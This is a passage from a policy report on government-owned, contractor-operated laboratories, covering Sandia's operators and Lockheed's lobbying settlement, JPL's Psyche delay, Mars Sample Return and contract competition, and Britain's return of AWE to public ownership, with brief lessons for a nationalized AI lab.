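The Energy Department narrowed the competition to Martin Marietta, an aerospace and defense company, and Battelle, which now helps run Los Alamos (both finalists are profiled in Sandia Lab News, 1993). It chose Martin Marietta in July 1993. Physics Today's *To Replace AT&T at Sandia, DOE Picks Martin Marietta* stresses that AT&T had run the laboratory at cost, so the new contract changed how the government paid for management.

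Very little changed inside the laboratory. Sandia Corporation passed from AT&T to Martin Marietta, so the staff kept the same nominal employer under a new owner. Al Narath, who had led Sandia under AT&T, stayed on as director until 1995.

Sandia Lab News' *Martin Marietta Assumes Sandia Management Duties* (1993) reports that Martin Marietta's president promised to preserve Sandia's stewardship of the nuclear deterrent while "adding value to its operation". The company also had a commercial reason to want the contract, because running government sites was a large business for it. After it merged with Lockheed in 1995, the combined company managed $5 billion to $6 billion of the Energy Department's money, nearly a third of the department's budget, according to Sandia Lab News (1995). Narath left Sandia that year to run the part of Lockheed Martin that oversaw these sites.

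The fee was modest. GovConWire (2014) put the contract's value to Lockheed at around $25 million a year, well under 2 percent of the laboratory's budget. According to NNSA's *Summary of FY 2011 Sandia Corporation Award Fee Determination*, the agency rated the company Very Good and paid it $8.5 million of the $9.9 million that depended on the evaluation.

Lockheed's contribution in return is less clear. Its manufacturing experience may have helped when the department moved production of neutron generators, which help start a weapon's chain reaction, from a closing plant in Florida to Sandia. But the department made that decision as part of its post-Cold War cutbacks, and AT&T had manufacturing experience too.

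The government extended Lockheed's contract without competition in 1998 and 2003. The contract was then due to end in September 2012, and in 2009 Sandia's managers began working to make sure Lockheed kept it.

### How the laboratory lobbied for its operator

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) reconstructs the campaign from emails, presentations and meeting notes. The campaign began with a team of Sandia employees whose job was to plan for the next contract. In March 2009 the team planned to persuade the new energy secretary, Steven Chu, to extend the contract without taking other bids, for seven years plus up to 12 more as an award term. If this Plan A failed, Plan B was to help Lockheed win the competition, partly by trying to influence the criteria for judging the bids.

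The team then worked out who could influence Chu, with advice from three consultants already working for the laboratory, including the firm of Heather Wilson, a former New Mexico congresswoman. Notes from a meeting with the firm record suggestions that Lockheed should lobby Congress aggressively but "keep a low profile", and that Sandia should look for colleagues of Chu's who might speak up for the company. The team turned this advice into a "Contact Plan", which listed the officials who would make the decision and the people who might sway them.

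Sandia and Lockheed officials then met the head of the NNSA in September 2009, and a senior Sandia official told a member of New Mexico's congressional delegation why the contract should be extended. In 2010 Sandia's staff wrote a white paper arguing against a competition. As late as May 2011, a member of the team was proposing "heavy Congressional support" if Chu refused.

The government paid for much of this work through the laboratory's contract, which, as far as the inspector general could determine, covered the employees' salaries and the consultants' fees. Taxpayers were therefore paying for a campaign to stop the government from considering other bidders, and Lockheed stood to collect the fee for running the laboratory. In a 2010 email, one official reasoned that employees could use operating money because no competition had started yet. The same official wrote that Sandia had done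 this to get the extensions of 1998 and 2003.

Sandia gave Lockheed access to federal officials and members of Congress that a rival bidder would lack. The laboratory's director was also president of the Lockheed subsidiary that held the contract (Washington Technology, *Lockheed prepares defense of Sandia Labs contract*, 2012). He and his staff dealt with these officials and members as part of their ordinary work, so they could easily raise the contract with them. The laboratory also sent New Mexico's delegation a yearly briefing that often included suggestions for more funding. A federal official warned in 2009 that this looked like lobbying, but Sandia kept doing it.

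Sandia argued that all this was legitimate because the purchasing rules encourage long-term relationships with research centers like Sandia and, before a competition formally opens, let a contractor give an agency information it needs to make a decision. The argument has some merit, since a sponsor can hardly review a laboratory without hearing from it. The NNSA also seems to have participated willingly. According to Sandia's notes, participants agreed at the September meeting that a joint team would work out terms and a rationale for the extension.

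But planning to have members of Congress press the energy secretary goes well beyond informing him. Sandia's own lawyers had warned in 2004 that neither Sandia nor the NNSA could tolerate "even the suspicion" that the laboratory was helping Lockheed compete at the contract's expense.

In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $4,790,042 to settle claims that it had used federal money for lobbying between 2008 and 2012, according to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). A Sandia spokeswoman told Chemistry World that the company had believed the costs were allowable (*Lockheed Martin subsidiary allegedly misappropriated public funds to lobby Congress*). The payment equaled about ten weeks of Lockheed's fee.

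Chu never granted the long extension that was the campaign's main aim, but Lockheed stayed for more than four years after the contract was due to end. In December 2011 NNSA (2011) announced that it would extend the contract without bids because it could not "afford the risk of disruptions" to Sandia's work. It planned to hold a competition afterward, but in March 2014 it postponed the competition for at least two more years. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the agency wanted to wait for studies of how the department managed its laboratories. At about $25 million a year, the extra time was worth roughly $115 million in fees.

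The inspector general did not show that lobbying caused these extensions, and the NNSA had its own reasons for them. The timing is still troubling, because the NNSA's field office had formally alleged improper lobbying in March 2013, a year before the agency postponed the competition. The operator's misconduct evidently did not make the government seek a replacement any sooner.

### Honeywell, since 2017

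When the competition finally came, 15 companies and four universities were interested (Hoffman 2016). The government received four offers, according to Federal Compass, a website that compiles contract data. In December 2016 the NNSA chose a Honeywell subsidiary, supported by Northrop Grumman and an association of research universities. None of the losing bidders protested, as Defense Daily's *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab Contract Award* reported.

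Honeywell already ran the government's plant in Kansas City, which makes many of the nonnuclear parts that Sandia designs. It could therefore offer the same combination of design and manufacturing as AT&T. This should make it easier to design parts that the factory can build, but it also makes the NNSA depend on one company for both jobs.

The competition hardly changed the fee. Honeywell could earn up to $35.4 million in the first 17 months of the contract, or about $25 million a year, which is what Lockheed had been earning. At Los Alamos, the 2018 competition cut the fee by almost half. Sandia's fee was already low, so bidders probably had less room to undercut it.

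Honeywell's fees also suggest steady performance. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525 Modification No. 0071* and Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525 Modification No. 0144* (2022) give the amounts below. The last column assumes that the company received its whole fixed fee:

| Period | Fixed fee | Award fee available | Total earned | Share of award fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
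| May 2017 to September 2018 | $25.3 million | $10.1 million | $34.5 million | 91% |
| Fiscal year 2020 | $20.3 million | $8.1 million | $27.4 million | 88% |
| Fiscal year 2021 | $21.4 million | $8.6 million | $28.8 million | 86% |

These grades are good, but most operators get good grades. More than 70 percent of Honeywell's possible fee was fixed, so the slight decline, which had reversed by fiscal year 2025, cost the company very little.

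In April 2022 the NNSA exercised all five of the contract's option years at once, which kept Honeywell at Sandia until April 2027. The agency cited the price, the company's past performance and the value of continuity (NNSA, 2022). It did the same for Los Alamos that year, making Los Alamos the third weapons site to have all its options exercised together, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*.

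With no contract options left, the NNSA had to hold a competition or justify not holding one. It chose to extend the contract by up to ten years, to April 2037, without seeking other offers. Defense Daily reports that the extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, nearly all of which is the laboratory's budget and not income for Honeywell. That would average about $6.4 billion a year, compared with the $2.6 billion a year the NNSA expected when it awarded the contract, so the companies that bid in 2016 were competing to run a much smaller laboratory.

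There is a reasonable case for the extension. Honeywell has earned good grades, and the government is modernizing its nuclear weapons. In 2014, the inspector general described the Energy Department's own policy as recognizing that competitions are slow, costly and disruptive, and that many of the improvements that follow them could have happened anyway. Competitions can also fail. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites* describes how the agency canceled an award worth up to $28 billion for two other sites and extended the existing operator's contract instead.

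The same policy still preferred full and open competition, and there is a strong argument for following it here. Four bidders came forward last time, when the contract was worth less than half as much a year. Without new bids, the NNSA can't find out whether another operator would accept a lower fee or offer better managers. Honeywell's good grades show that it has satisfied the officials who grade it, but another operator might still do better. By 2037, Honeywell could have run Sandia for twenty years, almost as long as Lockheed did, after winning a single competition.

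### Profit, public service and continuity

Sandia's record gives little evidence that a fee corrupts research or that good management requires one. AT&T ran the laboratory for 44 years without a fee, and there is no clear sign that its technical work got better or worse when Martin Marietta began earning one in 1993. The comparison is rough, because the director and most of the staff stayed on, and the end of the Cold War changed the laboratory's work.

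The motives had more effect on the operators' own decisions. AT&T took on Sandia out of a sense of public service, with a president's letter and an antitrust suit in the background, but that sense of service didn't keep it there once the work became less attractive. Lockheed wanted to stay, and its subsidiary broke the government's trust to help it do so. The yearly fee was tiny for a company of Lockheed's size, so Lockheed probably also valued the contract for its prestige, low risk and contacts. If so, an operator will do more to keep a laboratory than one would expect from the fee alone.

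Continuity is a harder motive for outsiders to judge, because an operator that wants to avoid a competition and a sponsor that honestly fears one will both warn of disruption. The NNSA's 2011 warning closely resembled the talking points that Sandia's team had prepared in 2009. The resemblance doesn't show that the lobbying worked, since the argument is partly true and officials could easily have reached it themselves.

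The argument against holding a competition becomes more persuasive as the operator's record improves. The drawbacks of a competition are immediate and obvious, while the benefits depend on an unknown bidder doing better than a company that is already doing well. An official who replaces a good operator with a worse one will take the blame, but nobody will blame an official for missing the chance to get a better one. Potential rivals can see this too, and because bids are expensive to prepare, few companies will want to make one if they expect the existing operator to win.

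The NNSA's current choices fit this pattern. It is seeking a new contract for the Savannah River Site, where the operator recently earned less than half of its milestone fees. Bennet (2026) reports in *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* that the agency has used its last option to extend the current contract. At Sandia, where the operator's grades are good, the agency has decided not to look for alternatives.

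## The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, run by a university for NASA

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), near Pasadena, California, builds and flies robotic spacecraft. NASA, the civilian space agency, owns and sponsors it, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has always operated it. Most of the work is unclassified, so outsiders can judge JPL more easily than they can judge a weapons laboratory. They can see whether a spacecraft launches on time and works, and NASA often publishes the findings when outside experts investigate a failure.

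JPL also depends on a few large missions. Los Alamos has warheads to maintain every year, but JPL needs NASA to keep starting new missions, and the end of a large one can leave hundreds of engineers without work.

### From a student rocket to a NASA laboratory

JPL traces its origin to Halloween 1936, when some Caltech graduate students tried to launch a small rocket in a dry canyon north of Pasadena. The launch failed, but the Army heard about the research and began paying for it under a contract with Caltech, according to the historian Peter Westwick in The Planetary Society's *JPL at 90*. The Army transferred the laboratory to NASA in 1958, the agency's first year. According to NASA (2026), every contract since then has gone to Caltech without competition. JPL is NASA's only FFRDC. Civil servants run the agency's other field centers, such as Goddard Space Flight Center.

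Caltech is more closely connected to JPL than the University of California was to wartime Los Alamos. Caltech researchers started JPL, and the Space.com article *Shakeup at JPL?* describes employees of the two institutions still working side by side on missions.

Many of JPL's missions have been major successes. It built the first American satellite, which went into orbit in 1958, and managed the first American soft landing on the Moon in 1966. It later built the first rovers to drive on Mars. Its Voyager 1 probe entered interstellar space in 2012, and by late 2026 was so far away that its signals took about a day to reach Earth. As at the weapons laboratories, the choice of operator may not explain the success, because NASA gave JPL much of its planetary exploration work and the money to do it.

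### Psyche misses its launch

Psyche is a roughly $1 billion mission to a metal-rich asteroid. JPL had planned to launch it in August 2022 but in June gave up on launching that year. The software that steers the spacecraft had arrived about eight months late, and the simulators needed to test it did not work together properly.

NASA and JPL's director appointed an independent review board under Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive. The board spent 15 full days at the laboratory and interviewed 77 people. It was not entirely independent, since seven of its 16 members worked for JPL or Caltech or had retired from JPL, but its findings were harsh. NASA's *Psyche IRB Recommendations* (2022) includes the findings and the agency's response.

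The board concluded that JPL had taken on more work than its staff could do. It was developing six large projects at once, along with many smaller ones. Psyche had no chief engineer and no lead engineer for guidance, navigation and control, the part of the project that caused the delay. Too many people had little experience for their jobs, and some were burned out.

Private space companies made the shortage worse. Many were close to the laboratory, paid substantially higher salaries and hired away experienced engineers. JPL isn't bound by civil service pay scales, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep them. The case is a useful precedent for a nationalized AI lab, which would have to compete with private AI companies for the same few people.

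According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), engineers noticed the problems in time to fix them, but their warnings did not reach the leaders quickly enough. Managers expected proof of a problem from staff before allowing more time or money. The project's risk reports contained many yellow warnings and no red ones, because managers disliked "going red". Remote work during the pandemic also cut off informal conversation. The board noted that team members exchanged valuable information at a Christmas party in 2021, when they met in person for the first time in over a year and a half.

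Overseers at several levels then failed to notice the problem. JPL's senior managers concentrated on hardware and asked too little about software. The part of the laboratory responsible for planetary missions had changed leaders three times and been reorganized once in two years. The board thought Caltech needed to understand the laboratory's problems better.

NASA had its own safeguard, a standing review board of outside experts who examine a project at set stages. The board had warned in May 2020 and again in December 2020 that the schedule was the biggest risk. The project team replied that it was dealing with the issue, and NASA accepted the answer. The board could not follow up because the next review was too far away.

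The operator was therefore mainly, but not solely, responsible for the failure. JPL chose the project's staff and managers, and its managers dismissed the warnings, but NASA had given JPL much of its excessive workload. In 2021, for example, NASA selected another JPL mission, a Venus orbiter called VERITAS, while JPL was struggling to staff its existing missions.

JPL and Caltech responded well, and theirs is a rare documented example of a parent organization helping to fix a laboratory. When Young's board returned in spring 2023, it found that JPL had assigned experienced leaders to Psyche, reduced departures and hired many mid-career engineers, including some who had recently left. Caltech had changed its employment policies to make JPL more competitive and had given its trustees' oversight committee more information about the missions.

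The board said JPL's response had exceeded its high expectations, but its praise is somewhat weaker evidence because so many of its members were from JPL. The board judged the changes to NASA's standing reviews inadequate, and NASA (2023) agreed that significant work remained. Psyche launched in October 2023, as the new plan required, which is better evidence of the recovery.

The delay also set back VERITAS, a mission that had no part in causing it. NASA postponed VERITAS by three years, to 2031 at the earliest, to free engineers for other projects and pay part of Psyche's extra cost. A NASA official quoted by SpaceNews (2022) said the savings would not cover all of it.

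### Mars Sample Return

Mars Sample Return was a much bigger project. The Perseverance rover has been collecting rock samples on Mars since 2021. NASA planned to send a lander to pick them up and launch them into orbit around Mars, where a European spacecraft would collect them and bring them to Earth. JPL managed the mission for NASA.

In 2020 an independent review estimated the project's cost at roughly $4 billion. In September 2023 a second review board, led by former NASA official Orlando Figueroa, reported that it would probably cost between $8 billion and $11 billion, according to Scientific American. The board also found a "near zero probability" that the lander and the European spacecraft would be ready to launch in 2027 and 2028, as planned. Even with a delay to 2030, the project would cost at least $8 billion.

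NASA postponed the project's next phase, SpaceNews reported. The agency's administrator, Bill Nelson, then invited companies and the other NASA centers to propose better plans, so JPL had to compete for its own mission. After the 2024 election he left the decision to the Trump administration. By April 2026 the mission had lost its funding, and by October the press described it as canceled. The rover is still collecting samples, but NASA has no settled plan for bringing them back.

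The mission's cost probably did more to end it than the general pressure on NASA's budget. In January 2026, Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut NASA's science funding almost in half and approved $7.25 billion, only about 1 percent less than the year before. That was enough to fund a popular mission at a reasonable price.

It's harder to say how much of the increase was JPL's fault. As the mission's manager, JPL presumably played a large part in making the plans that proved too optimistic. But NASA and the European Space Agency had agreed on the overall design and the launch dates, and the 2023 board criticized NASA's management of the program too. The outside reviewers in 2020 also badly underestimated the cost.

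The case also doesn't show that contractor operation leads to unusually large overruns. Scientific American compared the new estimate with the cost of the James Webb Space Telescope, the most expensive astronomy project in history. That telescope also went far over its original budget, and Goddard, a center run by civil servants, managed it. Young also led a review of the telescope's problems in 2018.

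### From a budget proposal to layoffs

The cost of Mars Sample Return alarmed Congress. In its bill for fiscal year 2024, the Senate proposed $300 million for the mission, 63 percent less than it had received the year before. NASA told JPL to plan for the lower figure before the two chambers had agreed on a budget. JPL announced layoffs in February 2024, less than five months after the review board's report. It was laying off 530 employees and 40 contractors, according to Mehr News Agency's *Budget cut led to layoffs of NASA employees*, which relays a Space.com report.

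The jobs disappeared so quickly because Caltech depends on NASA to reimburse its costs. Once NASA says it will pay for less work, Caltech must either cut jobs or pay the staff itself, which it could hardly afford to do for long. The Los Angeles Times' *JPL in limbo, Trump hovering* (2026) reports that NASA reimbursed $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, which appears to be about twice the budget of the whole Caltech campus. Waiting for Congress was also risky, because if JPL had kept spending at the old rate and then received the lower amount, it would have had to make deeper cuts in the remaining months.

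Three more rounds of layoffs brought the total to over 1,500 jobs by late 2026, counting employees and contractors. One of these rounds, apparently in 2025, accompanied a reorganization and eliminated about 543 jobs, judging by the California Employment Development Department's *California Supports Aerospace Workers Affected by Layoffs at Jet Propulsion Laboratory*. If so, that round and the first account for about 1,100 of the jobs lost.

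The Los Angeles Times' *Political play or budget fix?* (2026) says that JPL had about 6,500 employees in 2023 and 4,500 in 2025. The layoffs account for only part of this loss of 2,000 people, which suggests that at least 500 retired or left voluntarily.

Congress and NASA made the immediate decisions that led to the first layoffs, but the operator had some responsibility too, since lawmakers were reacting to a cost increase on a mission that JPL managed. JPL would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway. Of the six large projects that overloaded it in 2022, four had launched by the end of July 2025, and NASA had postponed VERITAS. Mars Sample Return was the large project that could have kept many of the engineers from those projects busy. The Psyche board had foreseen this danger, and its options for matching staff to work included aggressive hiring followed immediately in the list by accepting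 the risk of layoffs.

JPL thus went from a shortage of engineers to a surplus in about two years. A contractor can hire and dismiss people faster than the civil service can, which suits a sponsor whose needs change. But a laboratory loses expertise when it lets experienced engineers go, and the Psyche board had warned that training their replacements takes several years.

Caltech's fee is fixed, and the threat of losing missions is meant to motivate JPL. The layoffs expose a weakness in this arrangement. NASA withdrew the Mars Sample Return work, but Caltech's fee did not depend on a grade for its management, so most of the penalty fell on the staff, including support workers who had no control over the mission's cost.

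A budget proposal can do damage even if Congress later rejects it. For fiscal year 2027 the administration again asked to cut NASA's science programs by almost half, to $3.89 billion. Until Congress passes its own budget, NASA uses the request as its guide, which can slow grants and contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A renewed threat to JPL as the Trump administration tries again* (2026). VERITAS, which NASA had already delayed because of Psyche, appeared to be among the missions the request would cancel. Former employees said that people had been leaving JPL steadily and that those who stayed were looking for private money. Caltech's president said that a new arrangement for outside funding had brought in $50 million of work in about nine months. This is about 2 percent of what NASA pays JPL in a year, so JPL still depends almost entirely on NASA.

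### Caltech has to compete

Caltech's current contract began in October 2018. JPL (2018) announced it as a five-year agreement with five one-year options, worth up to $30 billion in total, nearly all of which is the laboratory's budget. The contract ends on September 30, 2028, and NASA will open the next one to bids for the first time.

Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, announced the competition for the contract to run JPL in May 2026. In a memo to staff, he complained about the missions NASA could have flown with the money lost to overruns and cancellations, and said the competition would let the agency examine JPL's management costs and overhead. NASA also argued that the growth of the space industry may have created other capable operators. Isaacman has denied that the decision was a direct response to Caltech's management and said the contract was "theirs to lose".

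Some observers suspect a political motive, because the Trump administration has tried to cut science funding and has punished states that voted against it. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, said competition was not necessarily bad for JPL but that he doubted this administration would judge the bids fairly. The suspicion is understandable, but Isaacman had called JPL's contract structure very expensive before he took office, and both missions were already in trouble under the previous administration.

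The fee is probably a small part of the expense. The Los Angeles Times reported it as $58.4 million for 2025 and, a month later, as $31 million a year in *Inside the race for control of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2026). It is unclear why the figures differ, but even the higher one is about 2.5 percent of what NASA reimburses. A new operator would have to reduce the cost of the work itself to save much money.

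More than two dozen companies and universities sent representatives to a meeting at JPL in October 2026. The attendees included the University of California, Texas A&M and Battelle, the three parent organizations of the company that runs Los Alamos. By late November, Texas A&M, the University of Southern California and Associated Universities Inc., a nonprofit that runs radio telescopes, had said publicly that they were interested in bidding. Lockheed Martin and Boeing had registered for an earlier briefing. A spacecraft manufacturer might bring useful experience, but it would have to supervise its competitors' work for JPL, and perhaps its own.

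NASA plans to issue its final request for proposals in the second quarter of 2027 and choose a winner in early 2028, according to its *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Competitive Procurement*. David Mitchell, who chairs the board that will evaluate the bids, apparently also served on the Psyche review board, so he should know the laboratory's weaknesses well.

The new contract would start on October 1, 2028. In *JPL Prime Contract Update* (2026), Rosenbaum, then Caltech's president, and Gallagher, JPL's director, said that the laboratory could have as many as five launches that year. If Caltech loses the contract, JPL will have to prepare for those launches while changing operators. The Psyche board found that repeated changes of leadership had already contributed to one missed launch.

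## Britain takes back its Atomic Weapons Establishment

The United States has changed the operators of its weapons laboratories but still uses contractors to run them. Britain used the same model at its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) for 28 years, then abandoned it. AWE designs, makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire, so it does the work of both the American laboratories and factories such as Pantex.

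### From the ministry to contractors and back

Aldermaston has worked on British warheads since 1950, and the state ran it directly for the first four decades. In 1993 the Ministry of Defence hired a private consortium, Hunting-BRAE, to operate the sites but kept ownership of them. In 1999, after a competition, it gave a 25-year contract to another consortium, AWE Management Limited, according to Wallace (2020), the defence secretary who later ended the arrangement. The second consortium took over in 2000. Its contract was much longer than Triad's at Los Alamos, which was initially for five years.

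By 2020 Lockheed Martin, which had also run Sandia until 2017, owned 51 percent of the consortium, and Jacobs Engineering and Serco owned 24.5 percent each. The government held a "golden share" that let it outvote the other shareholders, according to Newbury Today's *Ministry of Defence to manage AWE in government renationalisation*.

In July 2019 the ministry used a clause in the contract to start considering other ways of running AWE. In November 2020 Wallace announced that the ministry would take AWE back, and it did so on July 1, 2021, about four years before the contract was due to end.

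### A contractor that the government owns

The consortium had run the sites through a subsidiary, AWE plc, which employed the staff. In 2021 the ministry removed the consortium and became the sole owner of AWE plc, so the staff kept the same employer. AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) shows that the company still holds the nuclear licenses and runs the sites under a management and operations contract with the ministry.

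AWE plc is now a non-departmental public body, owned by the state but legally separate from the ministry. *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, explains that the staff of such a body are public servants but not civil servants. AWE is therefore closer to a GOCO laboratory whose contractor belongs to the government than to a government-operated laboratory in the American sense.

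The ministry also appointed a new board. The defence secretary is the only shareholder and approves the company's strategy and business plans, while the board supervises its management. Most of the outside directors are independent, but the ministry appoints one to represent it. The chief executive is personally answerable for the company's use of public money.

The ministry could have taken more control by making AWE an executive agency, which would have been part of the ministry and staffed by civil servants. Tom Plant and Matthew Harries, writing for RUSI, described this option but expected the ministry to prefer a separate body if it wanted flexibility and an easier way to involve private companies. Wallace said that AWE would continue to use private specialists, including to manage construction.

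Keeping a separate company may also have preserved outside regulation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which is independent of the ministry, licenses defense sites that the ministry does not operate. At sites the ministry runs itself, a regulator inside the ministry oversees nuclear safety. A government that nationalized an AI lab could similarly remove it from outside regulation if its safety laws applied to companies but not to its own departments.

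Ownership also made the ministry more explicitly responsible for old debts. In July 2022 the ministry guaranteed AWE's main pension scheme, according to UK Parliament's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Pension Scheme* (2022). The scheme's deficit fell from £209 million in March 2024 to £97 million a year later.

### The reasons for ending the contract

The ministry said it wanted a simpler and stronger relationship with AWE plc, more agility, value for money and a better ability to invest, according to Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology*. None of these reasons was a failure by the consortium, and Wallace credited the old arrangements with bringing stability. But Plant and Harries read the decision as a conclusion that the GOCO model was not working, and noted that government officials and AWE staff had complained about it for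 years.

The safety record gave some grounds for the takeover. In 2018 a court fined AWE plc £1 million after the company admitted offenses connected with an electrical incident, and by the time the takeover was announced it faced prosecution over another. Aldermaston had also been under "enhanced" regulation for years, with more frequent and detailed inspections, while about three-quarters of the sites licensed by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) needed only routine attention in 2018–19. ONR was concerned about AWE's aging buildings and its ability to prepare good safety documents, though it continued to judge the sites safe to operate.

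The construction record was worse. The largest project was MENSA, a new building at Burghfield for assembling and dismantling warheads. When the ministry approved it in 2011, it expected MENSA to cost £734 million and to open in 2017. By late 2019 it expected a cost of £1,806 million and an opening in 2023. These figures come from the National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020), a report by the body that audits the government for Parliament. The report also breaks down the increase:

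| Main reason for the extra cost of MENSA | Amount |
|---|---|
| Construction began before the requirements or designs were clear | £399 million |
| Changes to project management or the commercial approach | £150 million |
| Additional fees for the contractor | £97 million |
| Contractor failed to deliver on time or to the required quality | £87 million |
| Other | £339 million |
| Total | £1,072 million |

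In its own breakdown of these costs, the ministry attributed only 8 percent of the increase directly to poor performance by contractors, even though it had an interest in blaming the contractor. The largest item came from a risk the ministry took because it wanted the building soon. The inside and outside were designed separately and did not match, and the ministry and AWE then spent three years revising the project.

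The breakdown probably understates the operator's responsibility, because the categories overlap. AWE supervised its subcontractors badly, which led to misleading progress reports and needlessly complex designs, including for the blast doors. However, the ministry didn't notice the poor progress until late 2013 or understand the scale of the problem until 2015. It had included MENSA in a £20 billion warhead program, which made the project's own budget hard to follow.

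The £97 million in extra fees is the clearest example of a conflict between the shareholders' interests and the government's. Until 2016, if the ministry postponed work to save money in the current year, the postponed cost counted as a saving under the contract, and AWE received a share of it. The ministry also kept paying management fees during the delays. The contractor could therefore earn more when a project was late. But the ministry had agreed to these terms, and its own budget cuts caused some of the postponements.

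Other evidence suggests that the consortium was not the main problem. The National Audit Office examined two more of the ministry's nuclear construction projects, at sites run by Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, and found overruns of 45 and 116 percent. The ministry had started building too early at both. The auditors complained that the ministry was repeating mistakes made more than 30 years before, when it still ran AWE itself.

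### The case for a better contract

The ministry had corrected some of the contract's worst terms before ending it. A renegotiation in 2016 gave the ministry a clearer view of AWE's costs and let the two sides reset the scope, schedule and cost of work every one to three years. AWE also renegotiated with its own suppliers. In 2014, more than 90 percent of their contracts reimbursed the suppliers' costs, so the ministry paid for any increase. After the renegotiation, 85 percent had a firm price or a target cost.

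In 2017 AWE hired Costain, a construction company, to manage MENSA. The building was complete by October 2019, but its equipment was not. An independent review in 2018 found that supervision of the AWE projects had improved significantly. Prospect's *NAO report on nuclear-regulated sites highlights need for investment in skills* (2020) also reported that things were much better than in 2016. Prospect, a union that represents AWE staff, partly credited cooperation among unions, the ministry and the regulator.

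The National Audit Office recommended contracts that made operators share more of the financial risk, but it didn't recommend nationalizing any of the operators. Plant and Harries doubted that the ministry would run AWE better, because it had lost much of its nuclear expertise and relied on staff on loan from AWE for specialist knowledge. They also suspected that ministers' repeated delays in deciding on a new warhead had made it harder to know what AWE should build.

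Supporters of renationalization can reply that no contract could have transferred much risk. The ministry needs warheads, and no other British site can make them, so it can't credibly threaten to take its work elsewhere. An independent review in 2017 found that even the improved contract was poorly suited to a long project like MENSA. If the government will pay for nearly every failure, it has little reason to pay private shareholders a fee for managing the risk.

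Saving money on fees is a weaker argument for public ownership. In the year to March 2025, AWE plc earned a fee of £2.2 million on revenue of £2.15 billion, or about 0.1 percent, and paid no dividend. At Triad's rate of 2.3 percent, the fee would have been about £49 million. The saving is worthwhile, but it would take more than 20 years to pay for the overrun on MENSA. Public ownership will make a large difference only if it improves how the work is managed.

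Ownership does give the ministry an easier way to intervene. AWE's directors say that replacing the company as operator would require lengthy regulatory and other processes. The ministry can now change the company's leaders without replacing the operator or holding a competition. However, it is now both the company's owner and its main customer, so it may be slower to admit failures for which it shares the blame.

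### The record since 2021

Relations with staff started badly, with the union Prospect accusing AWE of completely failing to engage with its workforce before the transfer (*Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles*, 2021). Its complaint was about how AWE carried out the change, and doesn't show that the union wanted the consortium to stay.

The best outside evidence of improvement since then is that ONR returned Aldermaston to routine regulation in March 2025, after more than ten years of closer oversight. The regulator cited better leadership, decision-making and internal checks. This is a success for the public company, although relations with the regulator had started to improve under the consortium.

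AWE's own delivery figures are mixed. In the year to March 2025 it completed 94 percent of its planned milestones, up from 85 percent the year before. But it delivered only 63 percent of its priority orders, and its ten most sensitive major pieces of equipment were available only 62 percent of the time. The target for both was 85 percent. AWE mostly blames old facilities and equipment, which the new owner inherited.

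AWE's costs are still rising, mainly because it is doing more work. Its revenue, mostly the ministry's reimbursement of its costs, grew by 18 percent in a year. AWE spent 8 percent less than its original budget for the main warhead program, largely because it paused some construction while it looked for cheaper or faster ways to build. It counted £34 million as efficiency savings, about 1.6 percent of its spending on the program.

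AWE has hired a record number of people, including about 500 apprentices, graduates and students on placements. Only about 6 percent of its staff left during the year, but it had 12 percent fewer workers than it thought it needed. Despite this shortage, it announced a redundancy program in November 2025 as part of a reorganization. Members of the Prospect union went on strike on March 12, 2026, according to ONR (2026). The redundancies may have contributed to the dispute, but whatever its cause, the strike shows that public ownership did not secure good relations between AWE and its staff.

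The ONR report also describes the prosecution of a contractor, Balfour Beatty, over a death at an AWE construction site. The company pleaded not guilty in March 2026 to failing to protect its employee and others. As the case illustrates, a state-owned operator still depends on private companies for much of its building work.

Plant and Harries hoped that public ownership would make AWE more open, because the Freedom of Information Act would now apply to it. The act does apply, but AWE has not always complied. In August 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the act, issued a formal decision against AWE for failing to answer a request made in May. AWE claimed that it had never received the request. Pashby (2026), in *WhatDoTheyKnow provides proof it sent Freedom Of Information request to AWE*, reports digital evidence that the request was sent, though his own publication had made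 the request. An outsider couldn't have obtained such a decision against AWE when it was privately owned.

It is hard to say how much the change of ownership contributed to this record. The government announced a new warhead, now called Astraea, in February 2020, nine months before it decided to take AWE back. The new program brought money and interesting work, which would probably have helped recruitment under the consortium too. It also put more pressure on old buildings, which might have caused delays under any owner. Some of the management improvements date from 2016, so comparing the years before and after 2021 would overstate the benefits of public ownership.

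The reconstruction of Aldermaston, where more than half of the 1,200 buildings date from before 1960, will be a fairer test. AWE expects to apply this winter for outline permission to build the Future Materials Campus, according to Hinman's *Plans for 10-year nuclear weapons factory rebuild* (2026). The work would take ten years and form part of a £15 billion investment in the warhead program. The ministry has already bought 139 acres next to the site, according to *Billions to be spent on Britain's nuclear bomb factory* (2026) by CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

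When AWE became a public company, the early mistakes on MENSA had already been made and most of the money had been spent, but AWE is seeking permission for the new campus as a public company. Main construction should begin within two to three years. The ministry will again want the buildings quickly, because it needs them for Astraea, and it will have to decide how much of the design AWE must finish before the builders start.

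## Cost overruns in Energy Department construction projects

The US Energy Department has had even larger cost overruns at its contractor-run sites than Britain had on MENSA. The operator usually manages construction as well as research or production. It hires the builders and equipment makers, while the department approves the plans and pays. These projects are therefore a good test of the claim that contractor operation controls costs.

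### From a stated need to a finished building

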